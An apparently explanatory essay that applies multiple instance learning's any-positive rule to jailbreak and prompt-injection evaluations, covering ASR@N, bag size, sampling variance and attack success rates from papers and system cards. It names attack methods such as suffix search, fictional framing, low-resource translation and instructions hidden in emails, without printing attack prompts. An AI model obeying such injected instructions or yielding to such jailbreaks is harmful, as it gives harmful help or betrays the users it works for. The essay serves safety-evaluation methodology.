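# The standard assumption of multiple instance learning applied to repeated jailbreak attempts

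## Bags of instances and batches of jailbreak attempts

Multiple instance learning is a form of machine learning in which the training examples come in groups, called bags, and each bag carries a single label. The members of a bag are called instances. All the early work in the field, and much of the later work, rests on the standard assumption that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. People who test the safety of language models often use the same rule. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Testers seldom stop at one attempt and may make anywhere from ten to ten thousand, and in many evaluations the model fails if any attempt succeeds. Researchers in multiple instance learning have had almost thirty years to find out where the rule fits and where it doesn't, so their work is a sensible place to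 start.

### Musks and keychains

*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduced multiple instance learning to predict which synthetic molecules smell of musk. A musk molecule works by fitting into a binding site, which is a pocket on a much larger molecule. This is hard to predict because a molecule has no single shape. Its bonds rotate, and each rotatable bond multiplies the number of stable shapes by about three. At ordinary temperatures, a molecule in solution changes shape all the time and is far more likely to be in a low-energy shape than a high-energy one. One or a few of the shapes may fit the binding site, and the others typically have no effect.

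Here the molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances. The molecule smells of musk if at least one shape binds to the target. As Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) point out in their survey, *Multiple Instance Learning*, nobody can observe the effect of one shape on its own, so the chemist gets one label for the whole molecule. For musk, that label came from human experts who smelled the compound. Their judgements varied widely between publications, and Dietterich and colleagues kept only compounds that had appeared in at least two publications and whose published judgements all agreed. Their first data set had 47 musks and 45 non-musks, with 476 shapes in total. The second had 39 musks and 63 non-musks, with 6,598 shapes, and shared 72 molecules with the first.

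The learning program therefore receives labels for bags but not for instances, and a negative bag label tells it more about the instances than a positive one. If a molecule with 60 shapes doesn't smell of musk, the program can rule out all 60, but if it does, the program learns only that at least one shape binds, not which.

Dietterich and colleagues described each shape by measuring the distance from the molecule's centre to its surface in 162 directions and adding four numbers for the position of an oxygen atom. They then looked for a set of permitted ranges, one for each measurement that mattered, such that every musk had at least one shape inside all the ranges and no non-musk had any. (The ranges form a box with sides parallel to the axes, hence the title.) Naive programs, which treated every shape of a musk molecule as an example of a musk shape, did very poorly. The best program, which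 tried to work out which shapes were responsible for the smell, predicted 89% of cases correctly. The second data set was harder for learning programs even though it had more molecules. Dietterich and colleagues attributed this to the number of shapes per molecule, which was about 65, against about five in the first data set.

They also explained the problem with an everyday analogy. A locksmith wants to know what shape of key opens the door of an office supply room. Each staff member has a keychain with one key that opens the door, but they hand over the whole chain without saying which key it is. The locksmith can't try the keys in the door and has only their shapes to go on. The non-musks correspond to keychains from people who work in other businesses, whose keys don't open the door.

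Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, give a tidier version, which they credit to Chevaleyre and Zucker. The task is to predict whether a given keychain is useful, meaning that it holds a key that opens a particular locked door. In the terms Carbonneau and colleagues use, a working key is a witness, a positive instance that makes its bag positive. A keychain with five working keys is no more useful than a keychain with one, which matters a good deal when the keys represent jailbreak attempts on a language model.

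The set-up also applies outside chemistry. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) applied it to stock selection and to photographs. In the photograph task, each picture is a bag, and the program has to learn what a person looks like from a series of pictures that each include that person somewhere.

### A jailbreak evaluation, step by step

An evaluation starts from a request, the harmful task that the tester tries to get the model to perform. Testers usually take their requests from a published list, such as AdvBench or StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used 50 requests from AdvBench. In one experiment, they put each request 100 times to Llama 2, a small and now old model from Meta.

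The tester next needs a wording, a particular prompt that expresses the request. It can be the sentence on the list, as it was in this experiment, or a version produced by an attack method. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight such methods in the main part of their study, including translation into languages with little training data, fictional framing and automated search for a suffix. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the unaltered request as an attack that changes nothing. This is convenient because plain repetition and elaborate attacks can then be described in the same terms.

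The tester sends the wording, and the model returns one of the many completions it might have given. The wording and its completion form an attempt, and attempts are the instances of a jailbreak evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues collected 5,000 attempts in this experiment, 100 in each of 50 bags.

Then a judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or a second language model with written scoring instructions. Some judges give a score on a scale, and the tester picks a threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no.

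Finally, the tester divides the number of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded by the total number of requests. This is the attack success rate, written ASR@N when each request gets N attempts and called the one-shot rate when each gets only one. For Llama 2, ASR@100 was 100% when the judge was a program looking for refusal phrases, and 50% when the judge was a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. In the main part of the study, the same requests, unaltered, had a success rate of zero against Llama 2 under both judges. Some of the 5,000 completions were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and the program counts such text as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, so the 100% is surely too high as a measure of harmful help. The 50% is harder to dismiss, though Nguyen and colleagues did not check that judge against human labels.

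The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues observe, since it suggests the share of attacks that succeed. What it gives is the share of goals that the attacker reached. The two can be far apart. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports both for a small Qwen model, which answered each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests 25 times:

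| Condition | Unsafe responses | Requests with at least one unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| With a basic safety prompt | 46 of 7,825 (0.6%) | 6 of 313 (1.9%) |
| Without a safety prompt | 485 of 7,825 (6.2%) | 57 of 313 (18.2%) |

Both columns describe the same behaviour, and the right-hand figure is about three times the left-hand one in each row. The failures were also unevenly distributed. With the safety prompt, six requests produced all 46 unsafe responses, nearly eight each, and the other 307 requests produced none.

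Developers publish both per-attempt and any-success figures, often as rates of successful defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test with a fixed set of adversarial prompts, scored by the proportion of attacks the model refused. It also describes a test with automated attackers that converse with the model and change tactics as they go. This test follows the any-success rule, so the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts the attacker is allowed. On its cybersecurity jailbreak evaluations, OpenAI gives per-attempt refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

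### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Asking a language model the same thing 100 times can be useful because its answers usually vary. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute the next probabilities.

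Suppose, for illustration, that after some harmful request the model assigns 97% of the probability to tokens that begin a refusal and 3% to tokens that begin a helpful reply. Most runs will end in a refusal. About three in a hundred will start by complying, and because every later token depends on the ones before it, those replies will often continue to comply. This is similar to the musk molecule, because the formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the chance that a molecule is in a particular shape. The setting that controls how freely sampling departs from the most likely token is also called temperature.

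*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this changes the outcome. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were tested on 876 harmful prompts, and each prompt was run under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that initializes the random draws). A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label. One prompt, which asked for a copyrighted passage, got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three fully compliant responses.

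The subject of that example is typical. Looking more closely at one of the models, Larsen found that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed on a label for 89% of the copyright requests, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Much of the disagreement between runs occurs when it is unclear whether the request is harmful, so the 18% to 28% should not be read as the share of dangerous requests that get through by chance.

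A tester can use greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Even then, the label changed between runs for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes part of this to the hardware. Graphics processors round the results of additions, the rounding can differ between runs, and a tiny difference is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Another part comes from the judge, a language model that does not always give the same text the same label. For one of the models tested, inconsistent judging alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes.

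This also happens with harmless requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites work from medicine, education and software engineering in which researchers asked a model the same question repeatedly and got inconsistent answers.

With enough repetition, rare answers turn up too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak wording. With one greedy answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to five requests (1.6%). With 10,000 sampled answers per request, that rose to about 232 (74.0%). The most resistant of the five models, Olmo 3 7B, went from one request to 56. These models are well behind the current frontier, and hardly anyone would ask the same question 10,000 times.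 But people send language models billions of queries a day, and at that volume even an answer with a one in 10,000 chance matters.

### The two settings side by side

The chemist has a verdict on the molecule and wants to know about its shapes, whereas the tester has a verdict on each attempt and combines these into a verdict on the request. But the judge's verdict is only a stand-in for whether a completion did what the request asked, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers generally can't observe this directly. A reader who sees only the published rate knows even less. Much like the locksmith, they know that some attempt in the bag worked, but not which one or how many others did.

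Two further differences affect how well results transfer. Dietterich and colleagues assumed that the learner has a complete list of a molecule's shapes. No tester has a complete list of a model's possible completions, so a bag in which every attempt failed is weaker evidence than a molecule with no smell. The tester also chooses which attempts to put in a bag, whereas nobody chooses which shapes belong to a molecule. Testers usually put all the attempts on one request in the same bag, in which case the terms match up as follows.

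| Multiple instance learning | Musk | Keychain | Jailbreak evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | a molecule | a keychain | a request, with all the attempts on it |
| Instance | one shape of the molecule | one key | one attempt |
| Positive instance, or witness | a shape that binds to the target | a key that opens the door | a successful attempt |
| Positive bag | the molecule smells of musk | the keychain is useful | the model fails on that request |

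## The standard assumption and the maximum

In a jailbreak evaluation, the standard assumption turns the judge's verdicts on single attempts into one verdict on the request. Foulds and Frank state it as a formula. Suppose a bag holds n instances, and let yᵢ stand for the label of instance i, which is either true or false. The label of the bag is then

Y = y₁ ∨ y₂ ∨ … ∨ yₙ

The symbol ∨ means inclusive "or", so Y is true if at least one label is true. Logicians call such an expression a disjunction.

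If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the same rule becomes

Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

because the largest of a set of zeros and ones is 1 if there is a 1 among them and 0 if there isn't. Five attempts with the labels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0 make a positive bag. ASR@N is then the average of Y over all the requests.

Researchers who evaluate jailbreaks routinely use this rule, but not under its multiple instance learning name. Nguyen and colleagues write it with the logical symbol for "there exists". Chouldechova and colleagues write it as a maximum and call it "Top-1". *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the "or" symbol and the name ASR@N, and *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses the term "OR-aggregation". All of these are equivalent when the values are zeros and ones.

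### Graded scores

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, describe the maximum as the natural extension of "or" to such scores. With this rule, called max pooling, a bag's score is the highest score among its instances, and a threshold turns that score into a label.

Nguyen and colleagues used a language model as a judge, which follows the StrongREJECT scoring instructions and rates each completion's specificity (s) and convincingness (c) from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other completion scores (s + c − 2) / 8, which lies between 0 and 1. A request's score is the highest among its completions, and the attack succeeds if that score is above 0.5.

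In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) keep both the highest score, which they call "harm severity", and a binary result, which is a success if that score is above the threshold of 0.5. Applying the threshold to every attempt and then taking the maximum gives the same binary result, because the highest score is above 0.5 exactly when at least one score is.

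The obvious alternative to the maximum is the average, and Sabato and Tishby put the two at opposite ends of one family of rules. For scores z₁ to zₙ between 0 and 1, the family is

((z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + … + zₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

with p anywhere from 1 upwards. (They work with scores between −1 and 1, which changes the scale but not the result.) Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p grows, the highest score counts for more and more, because raising numbers below 1 to a high power shrinks the small ones much faster than the large ones. In the limit, only the highest score is left. Mathematicians call the underlying measure of size a p-norm.

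Here is an invented bag of five attempts, scored with the StrongREJECT formula:

| Attempt | Completion | Specific | Convincing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refusal | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | vague answer | 2 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 3 | refusal | – | – | 0 |
| 4 | detailed answer | 4 | 5 | 0.875 |
| 5 | refusal | – | – | 0 |

The score of the whole bag depends on p:

| Rule | Bag score | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
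| Average (p = 1) | 0.250 | no |
| p = 2 | 0.426 | no |
| p = 3 | 0.525 | yes |
| p = 10 | 0.745 | yes |
| Maximum | 0.875 | yes |

The average is only 0.25 because three refusals and a vague answer offset the detailed one, but those four attempts don't affect the maximum. With the average, the result also depends on when the tester applies the threshold. Averaging the scores and then applying the threshold gives a "no", while applying the threshold to each attempt and then averaging gives 20%, the share of attempts that succeeded.

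Some evaluations only approximate the maximum. In another procedure that Nguyen and colleagues used, a scoring model picks one completion from the bag, and a separate classifier labels only that completion. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the same procedure for an attack called Generation Exploitation, which sends the unaltered request eight times under each of 49 sampling settings, producing a bag of 392 completions. If the classifier rejects the completion that the scoring model picks, the attack counts as a failure on that request, even if the classifier would have accepted one of the other 391. The reported success rate can therefore be lower than the rate under the true maximum, but never higher. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the two rates on Llama 2 models, the difference was modest.

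### More attempts, and copies of old ones

Adding a number to a set can't lower its maximum. Under the maximum, extra attempts can therefore change a bag's label from negative to positive but not back. If the tester adds five more refusals to the bag above, the maximum stays at 0.875, while the average drops from 0.25 to 0.125. The score under the rule with p = 3 drops from 0.525 to 0.417, which is enough to change the label. Added refusals can turn a positive bag negative under every rule in the family except the maximum.

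This lets a tester save money by stopping at the first success, since the bag's label can no longer change. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this in their definition of the attack success rate, where the number of attempts may differ between requests up to a common limit. But if the tester stops when the third of 100 planned attempts succeeds, nobody learns how many of the other 97 would have succeeded.

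Under the standard assumption, exact copies make no difference. If someone pastes the detailed answer into the log a second time, the maximum is still 0.875, whereas the average rises to 0.354. Foulds and Frank still define a bag so that it can hold duplicates, because some other rules count how many instances of a kind there are.

Sending the same prompt again differs from copying an instance, because it produces a new completion, which is a new instance and may have a different label. How much a repeat adds depends on how much the completions vary. With greedy decoding, most repeats give the same outcome, so 100 attempts may reveal little more than one.

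### An early use: the worst of 25 continuations

Researchers were measuring language models by their worst output before jailbreaks became a subject of study. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested how easily models produce insults and hate speech. They collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 continue them. These models simply predicted text and had not been trained to refuse anything. An automatic detector, Perspective API, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

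They drew 25 continuations for each opening and reported two numbers. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the openings. The toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. These correspond to max pooling and ASR@25 in a jailbreak evaluation, although this study did not involve attacks on the model.

For non-toxic openings, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52, and half of the openings led to at least one toxic continuation. For toxic openings, the figures were 0.75 and 87%. Neither measure describes a typical continuation. An opening with one toxic continuation and 24 harmless ones adds as much to the toxicity probability as an opening with 25 toxic ones.

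Gehman and colleagues also showed how much the maximum depends on the size of the bag, even when the model stays the same. They had each of five models write 10,000 texts without a prompt, then drew samples of different sizes from these and recorded the highest toxicity score in each. The expected maximum passed 0.5 within 100 texts for all five models, and 0.9 within 1,000 for most of them.

Bag size matters for one of Gehman and colleagues' own comparisons. They tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, and the best on non-toxic openings was PPLM, a method that steers the model's output during generation. Its expected maximum toxicity was 0.32, against 0.37 for the runner-up, further training on non-toxic text, and 0.51 for unmodified GPT-2. But Gehman and colleagues explain that they drew only 10 continuations per opening for PPLM, instead of 25, because it was slow, though the caption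 of their results table gives 25 for every method. If the number was 10, part of PPLM's lead may come from its smaller bags, since 10 draws offer fewer chances of a toxic continuation than 25.

Both measures are still in use. *Aya Model* (2024) applies them to a multilingual language model and notes that both rise as more continuations are sampled. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, and finds toxicity probabilities above 98% for toxic prompts.

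### Why the two labels can't be swapped

Foulds and Frank point out that anyone who uses the standard assumption has to be clear about which class is called positive. In most classification problems, this choice doesn't matter. A program that separates cats from dogs, for example, works equally well with the names reversed.

Suppose a tester calls a refusal positive and otherwise keeps the rule. The bag of five attempts above contains three refusals, so it is positive, and the tester would have to call the model robust on a request for which it gave detailed harmful help. The correct opposite of "at least one attempt succeeded" is "every attempt failed":

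not Y = (not y₁) and (not y₂) and … and (not yₙ)

A model is therefore jailbreakable on a request if any attempt succeeds, and robust only if all of them fail. With graded scores, if an attempt's defence score is 1 minus its harm score, taking the maximum harm score is equivalent to taking the minimum defence score. The bag's defence score in the example is therefore 0.125. OpenAI's test with automated attackers uses the minimum form of the rule.

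Robustness, which requires every attempt to fail, is easy to confuse with the "AND-aggregation" proposed by Monteuuis and colleagues, which counts a jailbreak only if every attempt succeeds. They propose this rule so that a prompt that works once in ten tries doesn't get the same credit as one that works all ten times. The standard assumption and AND-aggregation differ only on bags with mixed results, which the former counts as successes and the latter as failures.

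Because of this asymmetry, a positive verdict can also take less work than a negative one. One successful attempt is enough to establish that a model is jailbreakable on a request, and the tester can show that attempt to anyone who doubts the verdict. To call the bag negative, the tester has to make and judge all N attempts, and the verdict covers only those N.

### What counts as an instance

So far, a jailbreak evaluation looks like an ordinary case of the standard assumption, but the analogy bends in two places.

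The musk problem and jailbreak testing differ in who can see the labels. In the musk problem, the labels of the shapes are fixed but hidden, and working them out from the labels of the molecules can be impossible. Sabato and Tishby describe a data set in which every bag holds one positive and one negative instance. All the bags are positive, so their labels contain no information about which kind of instance is which. A jailbreak tester doesn't face this problem, because every attempt gets a verdict. Red teaming (the practice of testing a system by attacking it) therefore uses only the rule for combining labels and doesn't have to solve the learning problem the rule came from.

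The analogy also fits less well if an instance is a wording alone. A wording's completions vary, so it has only a probability of success, not a yes-or-no label. Feng and colleagues similarly assume that each request has its own per-attempt success probability, which nobody can observe directly, and that every attempt is a fresh draw of a wording, a completion and a verdict. The problem again has a hidden quantity, but it is now a number that the tester has to estimate rather than a label.

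Now suppose the instance is a wording together with its completion, which is what "attempt" has meant so far. Its text is fixed, and so is its label if the judge is consistent. But the bag is now a random draw, so a tester who repeats the evaluation gets different completions and perhaps a different verdict on the request.

Foulds and Frank describe a similar view in multiple instance learning, the "collective assumption", under which a bag is a random sample from a larger population and its label depends on the average over that population. The average suits this view because it approaches the population average as the sample grows. The maximum is less informative in large samples, because if a request has any chance of success, however small, a large enough bag will almost certainly be positive. A bag label therefore means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

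The choice of instance also changes the result. Suppose one wording of a request succeeds 10% of the time and another succeeds 20% of the time. If the wordings are the instances, the maximum is 20%. If the attempts are the instances and the tester sends each wording once, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 28%, assuming the outcomes are independent.

Published rates differ in a similar way, and Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for both versions. Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods, use it roughly in line with the standard assumption, counting a request as a success if any attempt on it succeeds. Yu and colleagues, who built an attack tool called GPTFuzzer, use it for the success rate of the single best prompt template across all requests. Suppose there are four requests and two templates, and each template works on a different pair of requests.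 Every request has a success, so the any-success rate is 100%, but the best template's rate is only 50%. Averaging over requests before taking the maximum can never give a higher figure than taking the maximum first. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest keeping "Top" for the any-success rate and "Best" for the rate of the best template.

### Learned classifiers that break the rule

A tester who computes the maximum automatically follows the standard assumption, but a program that learns to label bags from examples may violate it, even if its designers meant it to comply. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built a simple test for such violations and ran it on five prominent neural network designs.

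The bags contained artificial data points, each a list of 16 numbers. Positive bags held between one and four target points, mixed with background points. During training, every negative bag also held a very easily recognised marker point. At test time, the marker moved to the positive bags. Under the standard assumption this should change nothing, since a bag with a target point is positive whatever else it holds. But a program could also do well in training by learning that a bag is positive unless it contains the marker, a rule the assumption forbids.

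Raff and Holt measured performance by the chance that a program ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect program scores 1, and a program that ranks every pair backwards scores 0. Four of the five designs scored 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test, so they had learned the shortcut completely. Raff and Holt also count the fifth, a Hopfield network, as a failure, but it scored 0.495 in training and 0.488 in the test, so it had learned almost nothing. It doesn't meet their own criterion for failure, which requires a training score above 0.5.

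mi-Net, an older and less popular design, scored 1.000 in the test. It scores each instance separately and takes the maximum. The designs that failed can combine information from all the instances before producing a result, so they can use the absence of something as evidence. Passing the test doesn't prove that a design follows the standard assumption, because one method built to ignore the assumption also passed.

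Jailbreak testers could run into the same trouble if they gave a judge model the whole log of attempts and asked for a single verdict. Ninety-nine refusals might then outweigh one harmful answer. Raff and Holt mention a similar real case from computer security, in which attackers got malicious files past commercial antivirus software by padding them with harmless content. Judging each attempt separately and taking the maximum prevents this, because a refusal can't lower the score of another attempt.

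## What one bag contains: a request, a tester's budget or a whole model

Testers usually make one bag per request, but they could treat each attempt as its own bag, or put every attempt on a model into a single bag. Depending on how they group the attempts, they could draw very different conclusions about the model from the same log.

### One log of attempts, three failure rates

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 200 requests, or 20,000 in all, and every attempt independently has a 0.05% chance of success. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, but this simplification isolates the effect of what counts as one bag.

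If each attempt is a bag, the attack success rate is 0.05%, and the tester can expect about 10 successes in the whole log. If each request is a bag, it stays negative only when all 100 attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.951, so ASR@100 is about 4.9%. If the whole model is the bag, it stays negative only when all 20,000 attempts fail, which has a probability of about 0.000045.

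| Bag | Number of bags | Attempts in each | Chance that a bag is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20,000 | 1 | 0.05% |
| One request | 200 | 100 | 4.9% |
| The whole model | 1 | 20,000 | 99.995% |

The developer could truthfully say that the model resists 99.95% of attempts, and a critic could truthfully say that it is almost certain to fail, without the two disagreeing on any fact about the model. The per-attempt figure is useful for estimating what a single attack is likely to achieve. ASR@100 is more useful to someone worried about an attacker who wants one particular thing and will try 100 times to get it. The whole-model figure shows whether anything at all gets through.

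The whole-model figure also depends on how many requests are on the list. If the tester doubles that number, the model has twice as many chances to fail, but the expected ASR@100 stays the same.

A reader can't tell from the name "attack success rate" which bag the tester used. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen prompts before the model answers, defines it as the fraction of conversations that are jailbroken. If each attempt is one conversation, the rate for the log above is 0.05%. A tester who counts requests would report 4.9% under the same name.

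### Every model fails an unlimited test

A whole-model bag at least has a size. If the tester may go on sampling for ever, the verdict is settled before the test begins, because a language model gives some probability to every text. At each step, the probability of token i is

exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zᵥ / T))

where z₁ to zᵥ are the model's scores for the v tokens in its vocabulary and T is the temperature. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every token has a chance. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a product of positive numbers is positive. Some of the possible texts are detailed, harmful answers to the request. A tester who never stops will eventually draw one.

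The same is true of a program that picks tokens at random. It would be useless to a criminal, but with unlimited attempts it too would produce any given set of instructions. A bag of unlimited attempts therefore gets a positive label whether it comes from a carefully trained model, a carelessly trained one or the random program.

If a harmful answer is 300 tokens long and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 1%, the chance of drawing that exact text is 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. Many other texts would also serve the attacker's purpose, and their probabilities add up, so the chance of drawing one of them may be far higher. The verdict for unlimited attempts is the same whether that chance is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, although the difference matters greatly to an attacker.

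Some decoding methods remove the guarantee. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. Every other token has a probability of exactly zero, and so does any text that needs one of those tokens. Rounding can have the same effect on very unlikely tokens, and a separate filter can block a text after the model has produced it. But the remaining texts may still include harmful answers, so a cut-off doesn't make a model safe.

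Calling a model "jailbreakable" therefore requires stating a budget of attempts. Suppose a second model has a per-attempt success probability of 0.0005%, a hundred times lower than that of the model above. A budget of 20,000 attempts separates the two well, because the first model is almost certain to fail at least once and the second has about a 10% chance of doing so. With 20 attempts, both will very probably pass, and with two million, both are almost certain to fail.

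The number of attempts relevant to a tester's budget is smaller than a model's daily traffic, because most people who use a language model aren't attacking it. AI4I (2026), a research institute that tested two of Anthropic's models, argues from a model's millions of interactions a day, which would suggest a very large budget. But AI4I measured its success rate on deliberate attacks, so that rate doesn't apply to all of those interactions.

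### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the choice of bag as part of what a success rate measures. They distinguish an estimate, the number a test produces, from an estimand, the quantity the tester wants to know. In a medical trial, the estimate might be the share of participants who survived for three years, and the estimand the chance that any patient of that kind would. Suppose researchers compared three-year survival under the usual treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison still wouldn't show which treatment was better.

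To define the estimand for a jailbreak test, the tester has to specify what counts as success, which population the requests come from, and what the attacker may do and use. The tester also needs a rule of aggregation, such as the standard assumption. In slightly simplified notation, with J for the judge's verdict and R for a response, the estimands behind the one-shot rate and ASR@K are

one-shot: P(J(R) = 1)

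best of K: P(max(J(R₁), J(R₂), …, J(R_K)) = 1)

Both probabilities cover the random choice of a request and the model's random responses. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a researcher can raise a success rate just by switching from the first probability to the second.

Their main example comes from the paper by Huang and colleagues that introduced Generation Exploitation, the attack that collects 392 responses per request. On Llama 2 13B, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for GCG, an attack that searches automatically for a suffix to add to the request, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. But the 0.89 is a best-of-392 rate, while for GCG they ran the search for 500 steps and then scored a single response to the final wording.

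Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a one-shot success probability of only 1% has a 98% chance of at least one success in a bag of 392 attempts. If the probability were the same for every request and the attempts were independent, a one-shot probability of about 0.6% would be enough to produce a bag-level success rate of 0.89.

The actual one-shot rate was probably much higher than that. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models and found a one-shot rate of about 0.2 under most sampling settings. That is still below GCG's 0.31, so the ranking of the two attacks might reverse in a one-shot comparison, but this is weak evidence because the figures come from separate experiments.

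They suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the 500 wordings GCG produces during its search and count the attack as successful on a request if any of them works. Even then, the two attacks would need different access to the model, since GCG's search uses the model's internal gradients and Generation Exploitation needs only its responses.

Such differences can change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues found that a change in the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Readers usually can't correct for a mismatch afterwards, because converting one kind of rate into another requires a record of every attempt, and Chouldechova and colleagues often found that papers didn't even define their success rates clearly.

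### One method for every request

A high any-success rate can arise in two ways, and they have different consequences for safety:

- For every request, there is some attack that works on it.
- There is some attack that works on every request.

The second statement implies the first, but not the other way round. An attack that fits the second is a universal jailbreak.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measures that help to tell these cases apart. It starts from the fact that one attack often has many variants, of which researchers may publish only one. Here is an invented example with ten requests:

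| Variant | Requests on which it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | 50% |
| B | 4 to 8 | 50% |
| C | 9 and 10 | 20% |

Union coverage is the any-success rate when each variant counts as one attempt. Here it is 100%, while the best variant reaches 50%. The paper also defines a sensitivity measure, the gap between the best rate and the average rate divided by the best rate. The average here is 40%, so the sensitivity is 0.2. It would be close to 1 if one variant out of many produced nearly all the successes.

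The paper recommends union coverage to developers deciding what to fix first, since it includes every request that any tested variant can reach. An attacker may care more about universality. In the example, an attacker with a new request has to find out which variant works on it, if any does, and be able to recognise a good answer, whereas one with a universal jailbreak does the difficult work once and can then reuse the method or pass it on. A search for a universal jailbreak can therefore fail even when the any-success rate is 100%.

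In practice, universality is a matter of degree. Anthropic considers four aspects of a jailbreak's severity. One is breadth, the number of different harmful tasks on which the jailbreak works. The others are how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how much human effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. A narrow jailbreak that adds little would be a witness under the standard assumption, but it would rank low on this scale.

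Disputes are likely when people use the word "jailbreak" without such qualifications. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

### Attempt counts in system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives success rates for several numbers of attempts. The card dates from September, and Anthropic released the next version of the model two months later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

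Most of these figures are for prompt injection, where the attacker isn't the user, unlike in a jailbreak. An outsider hides an instruction in material that the model processes for a user, such as an email, and the attack succeeds if the model obeys the instruction. The arithmetic of bags is the same, with a test scenario in place of the request.

One test used 37 scenarios and 1,804 ready-made attacks. Gray Swan, a company that organises attack competitions, ran it and reported the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

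| Model (prompt injection) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best result from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most other models were between 24% and 53%.

Other tests used attackers that had practised on the test scenarios or on an earlier model. For these, Anthropic gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The results for Fable 5.1, without the extra protections against prompt injection that its products have, were as follows:

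| Prompt-injection test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

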